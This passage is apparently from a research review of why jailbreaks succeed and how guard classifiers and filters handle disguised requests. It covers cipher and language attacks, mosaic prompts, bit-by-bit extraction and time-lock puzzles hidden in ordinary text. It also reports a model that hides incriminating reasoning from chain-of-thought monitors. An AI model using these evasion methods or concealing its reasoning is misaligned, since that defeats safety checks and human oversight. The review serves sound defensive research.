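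The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two when tested on methods used in their training. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of the training. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral 8B, a model with little safety training, did consistently well on omitted methods.

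A probe that does worse than guessing has learned a pattern that tends to predict the wrong outcome on the new attack. This is evidence against a single internal pattern shared by all jailbreaks, and it suggests that a probe trained on Base64 may not detect an invented alphabet. It is weaker evidence about recognising harm, because the probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, which can result from a failure to recognise harm or a failure to refuse. The training sets were also much smaller than 10,800, because half of each set had to be successful attempts and the median method succeeded only 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

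Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. Nonlinear probes worked better for this than linear ones, which is another reason to doubt that a single direction explains every jailbreak.

### A probe result that its authors withdrew

Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University asked why the harm gap shrinks when Cyrillic lookalikes replace Latin letters. The models might no longer represent the harm, or they might represent it without using it to decide when to refuse. The researchers trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the disguised versions. It separated them almost perfectly on all four models, which seemed to show that the models still represented the harm.

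But the disguised requests were versions of the same requests used to train the probe. If a model can decode the letters, its activation for a disguised "How do I bake bread?" will be close to its activation for the plain question. The probe can then label the disguised version correctly without detecting harm, because the plain question was labelled harmless in its training data. The usual check, which compares a probe with others trained on shuffled labels, did not reveal this mistake.

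When Zhang and colleagues kept the test requests out of the training data, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. They withdrew the result. Even the lower scores should be interpreted cautiously, because the harmful requests were longer on average (86 characters against 74), and length alone scored 0.65, slightly above the lowest corrected score.

The corrected scores were also lower than those for plain text, which hints that the disguise damages the representation of harm. The researchers say they would need more requests, and an experiment that changes the activations to see the effect, before concluding that. So nobody has good evidence about which failure is more common for encoded text. The same mistake could affect any study that trains a probe on plain requests and tests it on translated or encoded copies.

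### Parameters behind harmful answers

Even if a model neither recognises the harm nor refuses, it still has to be able to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* investigated which of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, this ability depends on. The researchers took harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each parameter *W* a score:

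*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

The loss *L* is low when the model assigns a high probability to the harmful answer. Setting *W* to zero changes *L* by roughly −*I*, so a parameter with a strongly negative score *I* helps to produce that answer. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer under several jailbreaks and changed most general abilities little. Parameters chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend partly on the same parameters. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

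This suggests a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the disguise. If every harmful answer needs these parameters, a harmful request in an unknown cipher should fail without them, even if the model doesn't detect the harm. The experiments don't establish this, because the smaller models in the study either couldn't decode Base64 or rarely gave very harmful answers to requests written in it. That left little harm for the change to prevent.

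The altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the ability, so the method would not stop someone who can retrain an open-weight model.

### Can training connect recognition to refusal?

More of the usual training may not be enough. Tülu 3's later training stages improved the harm gap for disguised requests, but by no more than for plain ones. Chua and colleagues tried to train the connection directly. Their method, HARC, measures how closely the activations line up with the harmfulness direction (*p*_harm) and the refusal direction (*p*_ref). On a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty of

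max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a role-play attack gives *p*_harm = 0.6 and *p*_ref = 0.1. The harm signal is high enough and adds nothing, but the refusal signal adds 0.4, so training pushes it up. On harmless prompts, the penalty is for any positive signal. HARC applies the same rule to the start of the answer, to catch cases such as CodeAttack in which the harm signal returns late.

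Averaged over four attacks, the success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so they had not simply become more cautious. But the penalty trains each signal separately and doesn't force one to follow the other. If a new cipher produces no harm signal in either the prompt or the answer, a model trained this way has no signal to link to a refusal.

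### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, works on the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. It teaches the model the safety rules directly, whereas older safety training leaves the model to infer them from examples of good and bad answers.

To produce the examples that cite its safety policy, OpenAI gives a model each prompt with the relevant parts of the policy. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts before training, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.

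OpenAI reported that the resulting refusals carried over to encoded and non-English prompts. The work on activations suggests a possible explanation. When o1 wrote out a ROT13 request in English, it put the harmful words in the language where models most clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which should reduce recognition failures. Comparing the request with a rule then gives the model a reason to refuse, which should reduce refusal failures.

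Either step can fail. A model that decodes a message wrongly will judge the wrong request, and the self-jailbreaking experiments showed that reasoning models can notice harm and comply anyway. A high refusal rate on encoded jailbreaks is also hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless prompts in the same encodings.

### GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning is still central to OpenAI's safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps its models follow specific policies and resist attempts to get around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which it doesn't describe in detail.

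This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the prompts, if any, used ciphers, other languages or code. A model could score 91.5% by resisting role play and false claims of permission while remaining weak against requests written in an unfamiliar alphabet.

The system card describes a similar set of tests covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI ran them on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to defeat GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them. If the cybersecurity figures come from prompts of this kind, the difference between 59% and 91.5% partly reflects which models the prompts were designed to defeat.

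OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, a step that many studies omit. Astra's high scores therefore can't come only from training on the same attacker's data. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that changed their approach over several turns. The new attackers may still have used familiar kinds of disguise, and OpenAI doesn't report separate results for each representation.

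If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times against a 91.5% refusal rate would get past the model's refusals at least once about 83% of the time. Some of the resulting answers would be useless, and the production classifiers might stop others.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely, so its overall improvement doesn't seem to come from general caution. OpenAI gives no separate figures for harmless requests in Base64 or Zulu, so it is unknown whether Astra also refuses those less often.

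Astra's chain of thought may also be less useful for explaining why a refusal failed. With o1, a reader could see the model decode the ROT13 message and identify the problem. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they may not describe ordinary use. But if Astra answered a disguised request without mentioning harm in its reasoning, the omission would be weak evidence that it had failed to recognise the harm.

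## Guard classifiers tested across languages, encodings and formats

A model that seldom refuses requests in Zulu or Base64 can still be part of a safe system if a separate guard blocks what the model should have refused. The guard then has to understand the requests itself, usually with less capacity than the main model. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open guards with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Models of that size tend to learn fewer languages and encodings in pretraining than the large commercial models they might protect.

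Guard classifiers can also have narrow safety training. Google trained ShieldGemma on about 10,500 examples, while Alibaba trained YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million. Even the larger set covers only the languages and disguises its developers thought to include.

Guards also use less computation per message. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict in the first token it writes and adds an explanation only if the operator wants one. OpenAI's o1 wrote out a ROT13 request in English before refusing it. A guard that answers in one token can't write out a translation first, so it has to recognise the harm directly from the ciphertext.

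### Open guards on encoded requests

Wu and colleagues used 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The harmless ones came from real conversations and the rest from S-Eval, a test set in which risky requests are rewritten using ten kinds of attack. One kind encodes the request in Base64, a letter-shift cipher or something similar. Three large models labelled each prompt by majority vote.

The guards' scores are F1 scores, which combine two rates. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags:

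F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table multiplies the scores by 100.

| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 48.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 0 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.6 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 |
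| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 47.3 |

PolyGuard had the best score on the full set but one of the worst on encoded prompts. WildGuard and Octopus caught none of the encoded prompts labeled unsafe.

Even the scores in the forties are less impressive than they look. ShieldGemma's two sizes have identical scores on encoded prompts, which suggests that both flagged everything. Such a guard has a recall of 1 and a precision of *u*, the share of prompts labelled unsafe, so its F1 score is 2*u*/(1 + *u*). If so, ShieldGemma's score of 47.3 means that *u* is about 31%. Against this baseline, Llama Guard 3 was the only guard in the table that did much better than blocking every encoded prompt, and Qwen3Guard did slightly worse.

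The 31% is suspicious because S-Eval made its encoded prompts from risky requests, and the models that supplied the labels may have failed to decode many of them and marked them safe. The encoded prompts also aren't versions of the other prompts, so the drop between the columns doesn't measure the effect of encoding alone. A score of zero is still a failure, because the guard missed every encoded prompt that the labelling models recognised as unsafe.

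Larger guards did no better here, and the two largest in the table scored 0 and 15.2. On seven English benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of *HaloGuard 1.0* averaged 90.9, more than any other open guard its developers tested, including one with 27 billion parameters.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found that Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected encoded attacks much less reliably than the version it replaced, even though it scored better on standard tests.

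### Open guards in other languages

The same guards' scores drop much less when the language changes. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports scores for many guards on WildGuard's English test and on PolyGuard's test, which covers 17 languages. PolyGuard's developers made part of their data by translating WildGuard's, so the two tests are roughly comparable.

| Guard | English | 17 languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
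| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 88.5 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.6 | 86.0 | 1.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.6 | 85.8 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.4 | 74.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.8 | 68.5 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52.9 | 47.2 | 5.7 |

WildGuard, trained on English data, lost more than 12 points. The first three guards, whose safety training covered many languages, lost no more than two. PolyGuard flagged almost nothing on ciphers, so its multilingual training evidently helped little there.

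Testing guards in seventeen widely used languages is easier than testing them in Zulu or Somali. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English. One Qwen model scored 98.6 in English, but the researchers warn that such scores are a "deceptive ceiling" that does not carry over to low-resource languages.

### CREST

Nobody can collect good safety examples in every language, so it matters whether training in some languages carries over to others. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard on safety examples in 13 languages and tested it on 11 others. They started with XLM-R, a small model already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages.

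To choose the 13, they translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R. They averaged the activations for each language into a single point, then used a clustering program to sort the points into eight groups. From each group they picked one or two languages they considered high-resource. They then translated about 30,000 labelled examples into those languages and trained XLM-R to tell safe text from unsafe. Their list includes Swahili, which Deng and colleagues had classified as low-resource.

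The larger version of CREST, with 560 million parameters, averaged 86.3 in English across six tests. In the 11 new languages, its averages ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi examples scored 86.1 in Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. CREST scored 92.5 on Yoo and colleagues' prompts that mix several languages, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3.

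Training on Hindi outperformed training on Chinese by 3.6 points in a set of Indian languages. The choice between them mattered less in East and Southeast Asian languages, where training on Chinese was better by less than a point.

These results are encouraging, but some of the tests are easy to pass. StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. JailbreakBench has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If Bansal and Mishra used both halves, a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. CREST scored barely higher than that in Thai, at 68.6, and 78.1 in English.

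Most of the non-English tests were machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific material that people collected naturally, the larger CREST scored 56.8, compared with 75.7 for PolyGuard.

The languages were new only to CREST's safety training, since its base model, XLM-R, had already been trained on them. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a guard can apply its safety training in a language its base model was trained on. It gives no reason to expect the same for an alphabet absent from the base model's training.

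### When only the user's request changes language

An *agent guard* checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a payment or an email, before the agent carries it out. It reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and the proposed action. If someone asks "Ninawezaje kuoka mkate?" (Swahili for "How can I bake bread?") and the agent is about to order flour, the guard should give the same verdict as if the question were in English.

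In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether a guard's verdict depends on the language of the user's request, using 1,220 previously labelled actions. They translated the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and kept everything else byte-for-byte identical, so any change in the verdict had to come from the new request or from the guard's own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, they ran a placebo that changed only the spacing, then subtracted its effect. They also used six English rewordings to check whether new wording alone had the same effect as translation.

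Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, these are the average shares of verdicts that changed, after subtracting the placebo.

| Language of the request | Verdicts changed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| French | 1.5 |
| German | 2.1 |
| Turkish | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 4.2 |
| Amharic | 4.4 |

Rewording in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 points. Guards built for agents were the most sensitive to language. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, although it blocked fewer harmless actions as a result.

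The type of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion, blocked 5 percentage points more of them in Amharic than in English. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks. The worst, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 54% of attacks in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer in Amharic.

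Results for some requests changed far more than the averages did. When a request for a Paris hotel was translated into Turkish, one guard blocked 92% of the agent's actions on that task, up from 12%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that some guards react to a language mismatch, because the agent's notes often repeat the translated request in English. The test used only 58 different requests, so a few like this one can shift the averages considerably, and the researchers say their error margins are probably too narrow.

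Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, though the researchers tried Claude only in German, French and Turkish. When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It could judge these actions from the rest of the record, so the test doesn't show how well it would do when the verdict depends on a request in Amharic.

### UniGuard and the same case in different formats

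A message's format can affect whether a guard catches it, even when every word is in plain English. Suppose a bakery wants to keep its recipe secret. A user might ask for the recipe, an assistant might reveal it in an answer, or an agent might email it to a stranger. A guard trained only on prompts and answers may miss the leak when it appears as a line in an agent's log.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to give consistent verdicts across such formats, which they call *views* of one safety case. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a language model write conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs to go with the original prompts and answers. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on the resulting 8,482 examples, about 70% of which were agent logs.

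The training adds together three *losses*, penalties that the training tries to reduce. One is the usual classification loss, which penalizes wrong labels. The second is a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the guard's internal representations of views that share a case and a label, and pushes other views away. For a view *i* and a matching view *p*, it is

−log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / *τ*)]

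Here *z*ᵢ is a unit vector that represents view *i*, and the dot product measures how similar two views are. The sum covers every view *a* that the training compares with *i*, including *p*. The constant *τ* is 0.07, which amplifies small differences in similarity.

Suppose the direct request for the recipe has a similarity of 0.8 with the matching agent log and 0.7 with an unrelated case. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by 0.07 gives 1.43, so the fraction is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹·⁴³) = 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If both similarities were 0.7, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

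The third loss concerns confidence. Operators often let a guard decide when it is confident and send the other cases to a person, which is risky if the guard is confident and wrong. Let *c* be the probability the guard gives to its chosen label for one view, and *r* the average probability it gives to the correct label across the other matching views. The *calibration loss* is

0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

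If the guard is 95% confident about the agent log but averages 60% on the other views, the calibration loss is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two figures are swapped, the loss is 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence twice as heavily because a person can still review a case on which the guard is too hesitant. The total loss is the sum of the classification loss, 0.3 times the contrastive loss, and the calibration loss.

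They tested the resulting guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar interfaces. ATBench has agent logs in a new layout, and in the other two the guard must apply a policy that comes with each example. The table gives F1 scores. "Ordinary training" means training on the same data with the classification loss alone.

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | UniGuard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
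| ATBench | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 | 81.8 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 | 76.9 |
| Average | 23.6 | 55.7 | 68.7 | 75.1 |

The small guard gained 45 points on average, and its scores on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. Ordinary training on the new examples accounted for about 32 of those points. The contrastive loss accounts for the rest, since a version trained with it but without the calibration loss averaged 69.2. Adding only the calibration loss to ordinary training lowered the average to 48.2.

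The calibration loss brought the guard's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The average gap between the two was 43 points before training, 30 with the contrastive loss but no calibration loss, and 8 with both. With a confidence threshold set in advance, UniGuard could decide 73% to 78% of cases without help, compared with 34% to 42% for a version without the calibration loss. It made more mistakes on the cases it decided, partly because they now included some of the hard ones.

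Here too, "unseen" means only that ATBench's layout was new to UniGuard, which had trained on thousands of agent logs in other layouts. All the training data was synthetic or adapted from public datasets, and Pham and colleagues warn that real agents' records may be messier.

UniGuard's tests cover different interfaces, but all its views are in readable text, so the results don't measure how it handles encoded text such as Base64 or an invented alphabet. Researchers could add an encoded copy of each case as another view, and the contrastive loss would then pull the copy's representation towards that of the plain version. This would only work if a guard with 0.6 billion parameters could learn to read the encoding.

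### Decoding the text first

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a system that searches each prompt for passages that look like Base64, decodes them and marks them as decoded. A small classifier then processes the prompt. Without decoding, the researchers say, encoded prompts look much like harmless ones to the classifier.

The search needs some care because ordinary text can be valid Base64. The word "bake", for example, decodes to three bytes that don't spell anything. A sensible decoder would keep the decoded text only if it was readable, and would also keep the original in case it was never encoded.

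*Normalisation*, which turns lookalike letters back into ordinary ones, can also remove invisible characters. Some languages need certain invisible characters for correct spelling, so removing all of them could damage legitimate text.

Both methods work well for disguises with known rules. A program can also undo a simple letter shift by trying all 25 possibilities and keeping the one that gives English. But if a user invents an alphabet and explains it in the prompt, the program has to interpret the explanation before it can decode anything, and that is the kind of work the main model does. Layered ciphers need repeated decoding, and each attempt takes time. These limits already matter in practice for any guard that has to answer quickly, and theorists have tried to prove how far they extend.

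### Counting characters per token

A system can also look for signs of disguise without decoding anything, as the characters-per-token filter of Zychlinski and Kainan does. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it flags anything that averages below 2.92. "How do I bake bread?" has 20 characters and should make six tokens:

20 / 6 = 3.33

That is above the threshold, so the filter lets it through. After a three-place letter shift, the same 20 characters would make about ten tokens, an average of two characters per token, and the filter would flag them. The calculation adds almost no computation because the system has to split the text into tokens anyway. The usual alternative, *perplexity*, requires running a language model to measure how surprising the text is, and it separated the two groups less clearly.

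Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9% across four tokenizers. But about five of every six prompts in the test were encoded, which would be very unusual in practice, so the share of ordinary prompts that the filter flags by mistake is more informative. The published results for GPT-4o's tokenizer allow a rough estimate. Accuracy was 99.6% for Base64, the letter shift, leetspeak and binary, each tested against the same ordinary prompts. These encodings are very different, so the accuracy was probably identical because the same ordinary prompts fell below the threshold each time. With equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, a 0.4% error rate would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

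At that rate, if one message in a thousand were encoded, there would be about eight false alarms for every correct one. The researchers also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts they tested, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

Short words are one likely cause of false alarms. "Do I mix it or do I let it be?" has 30 characters and should make 11 tokens, so the filter would flag it for averaging only 2.73 characters per token. False alarms in other languages are a bigger concern. The second tokenizer, added for Chinese and Arabic, would not pick out Swahili, which uses Latin letters. "Ninawezaje kuoka mkate?" has 23 characters, so the filter would flag it if the tokenizer split it into eight or more pieces. All the ordinary prompts in the main test were in English, so the false alarm rate for Swahili speakers could be much higher than 0.8%.

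A long ordinary message can also hide a short encoded passage, because the rest of the text keeps the average high. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose checking a few tokens at a time. This should catch more hidden passages but probably raises more false alarms, since a few short words in a row would be enough to trigger one.

A flag shows only that the text looks unusual, so it may be better to decode flagged messages than to block them. A guard could then judge the decoded text, and a student's cipher homework might get through.

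Some disguises go unflagged because their form is ordinary. The riddle "What rises in the dark and meets the fire before breakfast?" averages almost five characters per token. "How do I paint clouds?" is just as fluent, even if a word list elsewhere in the prompt turns it into a question about bread. Unfinished programs can also pass if they consist mostly of familiar words. Harmless code full of brackets and one-letter names might be flagged. A guard has to interpret a harmful riddle or program to catch it or, like Anthropic's newer classifiers, evaluate the answer together with the request.

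## Theoretical limits of filtering

Developers can train a guard on more languages and formats and add decoders, and each step lets it catch more disguised requests and answers. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that no amount of this work will produce a filter that catches everything. Their proofs rest on assumptions that real systems meet only in part.

### Programs that no filter can fully judge

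*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about characters from rules about meaning. A keyword filter for "bread" enforces a rule about characters, while guard classifiers try to enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on anything that teaches the reader to bake bread.

The meaning of a computer program is what it does when it runs. Suppose a bakery wants a filter that can tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever print the secret recipe. Someone submits this one:

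```
run program X and hide its output
print the recipe
```

A program that runs another program, X, and then prints a disallowed recipe will print the recipe only if X eventually stops. A filter that was always right about such programs would therefore determine, for any X, whether X stops. This is the *halting problem*, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that judging the meaning of arbitrary text is *undecidable*, since the text may describe a program.

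The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but a filter can still be right about nearly all of them. It can also block every program it can't verify, though that would block some harmless ones too. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that virus detection remains hard in practice. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, adds that attackers may have no reliable way to find the cases a filter can't verify. The theorem also doesn't apply to a bread recipe in Zulu, which isn't a program with unpredictable behaviour, and a guard that misses the recipe does so because it handles Zulu poorly.

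### Any answer could be a disguise

Their next argument applies to texts of limited length, so it doesn't need idealised computers. It has three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible rewriting of it that the user can undo.
- The model can apply any reversible rule that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which rules the user knows.

Suppose the filter permits "It is sunny today" and forbids the bread recipe. There is a reversible rule that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. If the user has given the model that rule, "It is sunny today" stands for the recipe. The filter can't rule this out, so under the first assumption it must forbid "It is sunny today" as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text. A filter that follows the assumptions must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

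The proof is valid, but it treats a text as forbidden if it could conceivably be a disguise. A practical filter can judge by likelihood, and a remark about the weather usually has no prearranged secret meaning. The swap is also useless to someone who wants the recipe, because describing the rule to the model requires writing out the recipe. An attacker who doesn't have it needs a general rule, such as a letter shift, and the encoded text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can flag.

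The second assumption was doubtful for 2023 models, which made many mistakes with ciphers, but a model that can run code can apply most ciphers perfectly. The third assumption is easier to remove, because a filter that reads the request along with the answer may find the rule in the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

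A user can also split a forbidden answer into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests *mosaic prompts*. If a bread recipe were forbidden, for example, the user could ask in one conversation how long dough should rise, in another how hot the oven should be, and in a third what salt does to yeast. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole recipe, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them.

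Even a filter that permits only the answers "Yes" and "No" can let a disallowed recipe through one binary digit at a time. If the recipe starts with the letter "b", its first eight digits in ASCII are `01100010`. The user asks in eight separate conversations whether each of these digits is a 1, and the answers give the letter. A recipe of 500 characters takes 4,000 answers. A filter that checks only answers can prevent this only by permitting a single answer to every question. But the attack also needs a model that will work out the recipe each time and an input check that doesn't flag thousands of odd questions.

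Ordinary splitting is much more realistic, and Talos found criminals doing it with coding assistants. A provider can compare the conversations in one account, but a user can open several accounts or use several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat misuse as a computer security problem, with controls on which users and sources of text can reach which tools and data. For the most sensitive uses, they suggest allowing only pre-approved texts, which would make a model far less useful.

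### Time-lock puzzles

The other group's argument is about how fast a filter has to work. It uses *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message behind a chosen number of calculations that a computer has to do one after another. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner invented them in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996) to keep messages unreadable until a later time, such as an auction bid that nobody could read before the bidding closed.

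The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product, a starting number and the number of steps. In each step, the solver squares the current number, divides by the product and keeps the remainder. With the primes 23 and 47, the product is 1081. Starting from 2, ten steps give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 256 → 676 → 794 → 213 → 1048 → 8 → 64 → 853

For example, 256² is 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 676. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one.

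The maker can take a shortcut by using the primes, 23 and 47. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴. The maker can replace the exponent 1024 with its remainder after division by (23 − 1) × (47 − 1) = 1012, which is 12. Calculating 2¹² = 4096 takes four multiplications, and dividing it by 1081 leaves the same remainder, 853. Even for a trillion squarings, the maker would need fewer than 20 multiplications. Anyone can factor 1081, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

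The maker hides a message by encrypting it and adding the key to the final number. If the message is "bread" and the cipher moves each letter three places, the maker publishes "euhdg" and 853 + 3 = 856. The solver does the ten squarings to get 853, subtracts it from 856 to get the key, 3, and moves the letters back three places. A real puzzle needs a much stronger cipher, because anyone can undo a letter shift without doing the squarings.

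A puzzle fixes the number of steps but not how long they take. In 1999, MIT researchers published one that required about 80 trillion squarings. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing, 15 years earlier than MIT had expected. Nobody has proved, either, that repeated squaring has no shortcut, although decades of experience suggest that it has none.

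### The theorem on fast filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to prove a limit on filters that read only the prompt. Roughly, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it so that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that the squaring puzzle is as slow to solve as it appears.

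A prompt containing a written-out puzzle would look strange, so a filter could block it without solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues therefore hide the puzzle in ordinary text. For example, a program could write questions of the form "How do I bake/make bread/cake today/tonight?" by picking one word from each pair at random. If the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1, "How do I make bread tonight?" spells out 101. The attacker replaces the random digits with a puzzle and an encrypted request, both processed to look random. A fast filter detects nothing unusual in the resulting question.

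The model in the proof converts the words back into digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the digits contain no hidden request, it answers the visible question as usual. The method needs a source with a great many possible prompts, because a real puzzle takes thousands of binary digits and a list of 1,000 stock questions could carry only about ten per question.

### How much the theorem covers

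The theorem proves only that there is some model that no fast filter can protect, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, including future ones. The model in the proof has a special mode for finding and solving hidden puzzles. An ordinary model would need instructions to do this, and a filter could detect and block those instructions in the prompt even if it couldn't solve the puzzle.

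Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter has to work for every possible model if it is imposed by an outside body that can't inspect the company's model. A single counterexample is then enough to show that the filter fails. This is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on filters alone. It matters less for a company that trained both the model and the guard and has no reason to suspect that its model is such a counterexample. In the earlier version of the paper, Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses, since attackers stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed artificial.

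"Much faster" is also imprecise. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the formal proof covers filters that run for well under *t*^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were a million, the proof would cover only filters that run for well under 1,000 steps. A guard with a tenth of the main model's computation could fall outside the proof, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how large a guard needs to be.

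The experiments in the 2026 version are only loosely connected to the proof. Simple ciphers raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got past one small guard from 34% to between 66% and 88%. But a computer can undo a letter shift almost instantly, so the guard probably lacked the ability to decode the text, rather than the time. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (presented at a security conference in 2026) found the same difference in resources between deployed guards and the models they protect. A reasoning model used as the filter detected the attacks, but with up to 70 times the delay.

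### Buying more computation

The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computation as the main model, because that filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this capable could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe. The first objection isn't decisive, because the same model can do better as a checker than as an assistant, as GPT-4o did with harmful programs.

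The cost is a more serious problem. Suppose every message goes through a fast guard, and a share *s* also goes to a filter that takes 70 times as long. The average checking time, compared with the fast guard alone, is

1 + 70*s*

Sending 1% of messages to the slow filter raises the average processing time to 1.7 times the baseline, while sending all of them raises it to 71 times. A slow filter is therefore practical if the fast guard can identify which messages to pass on. It can do this for Base64, which is easy to spot, but not for the prompts in the theorem, which no fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

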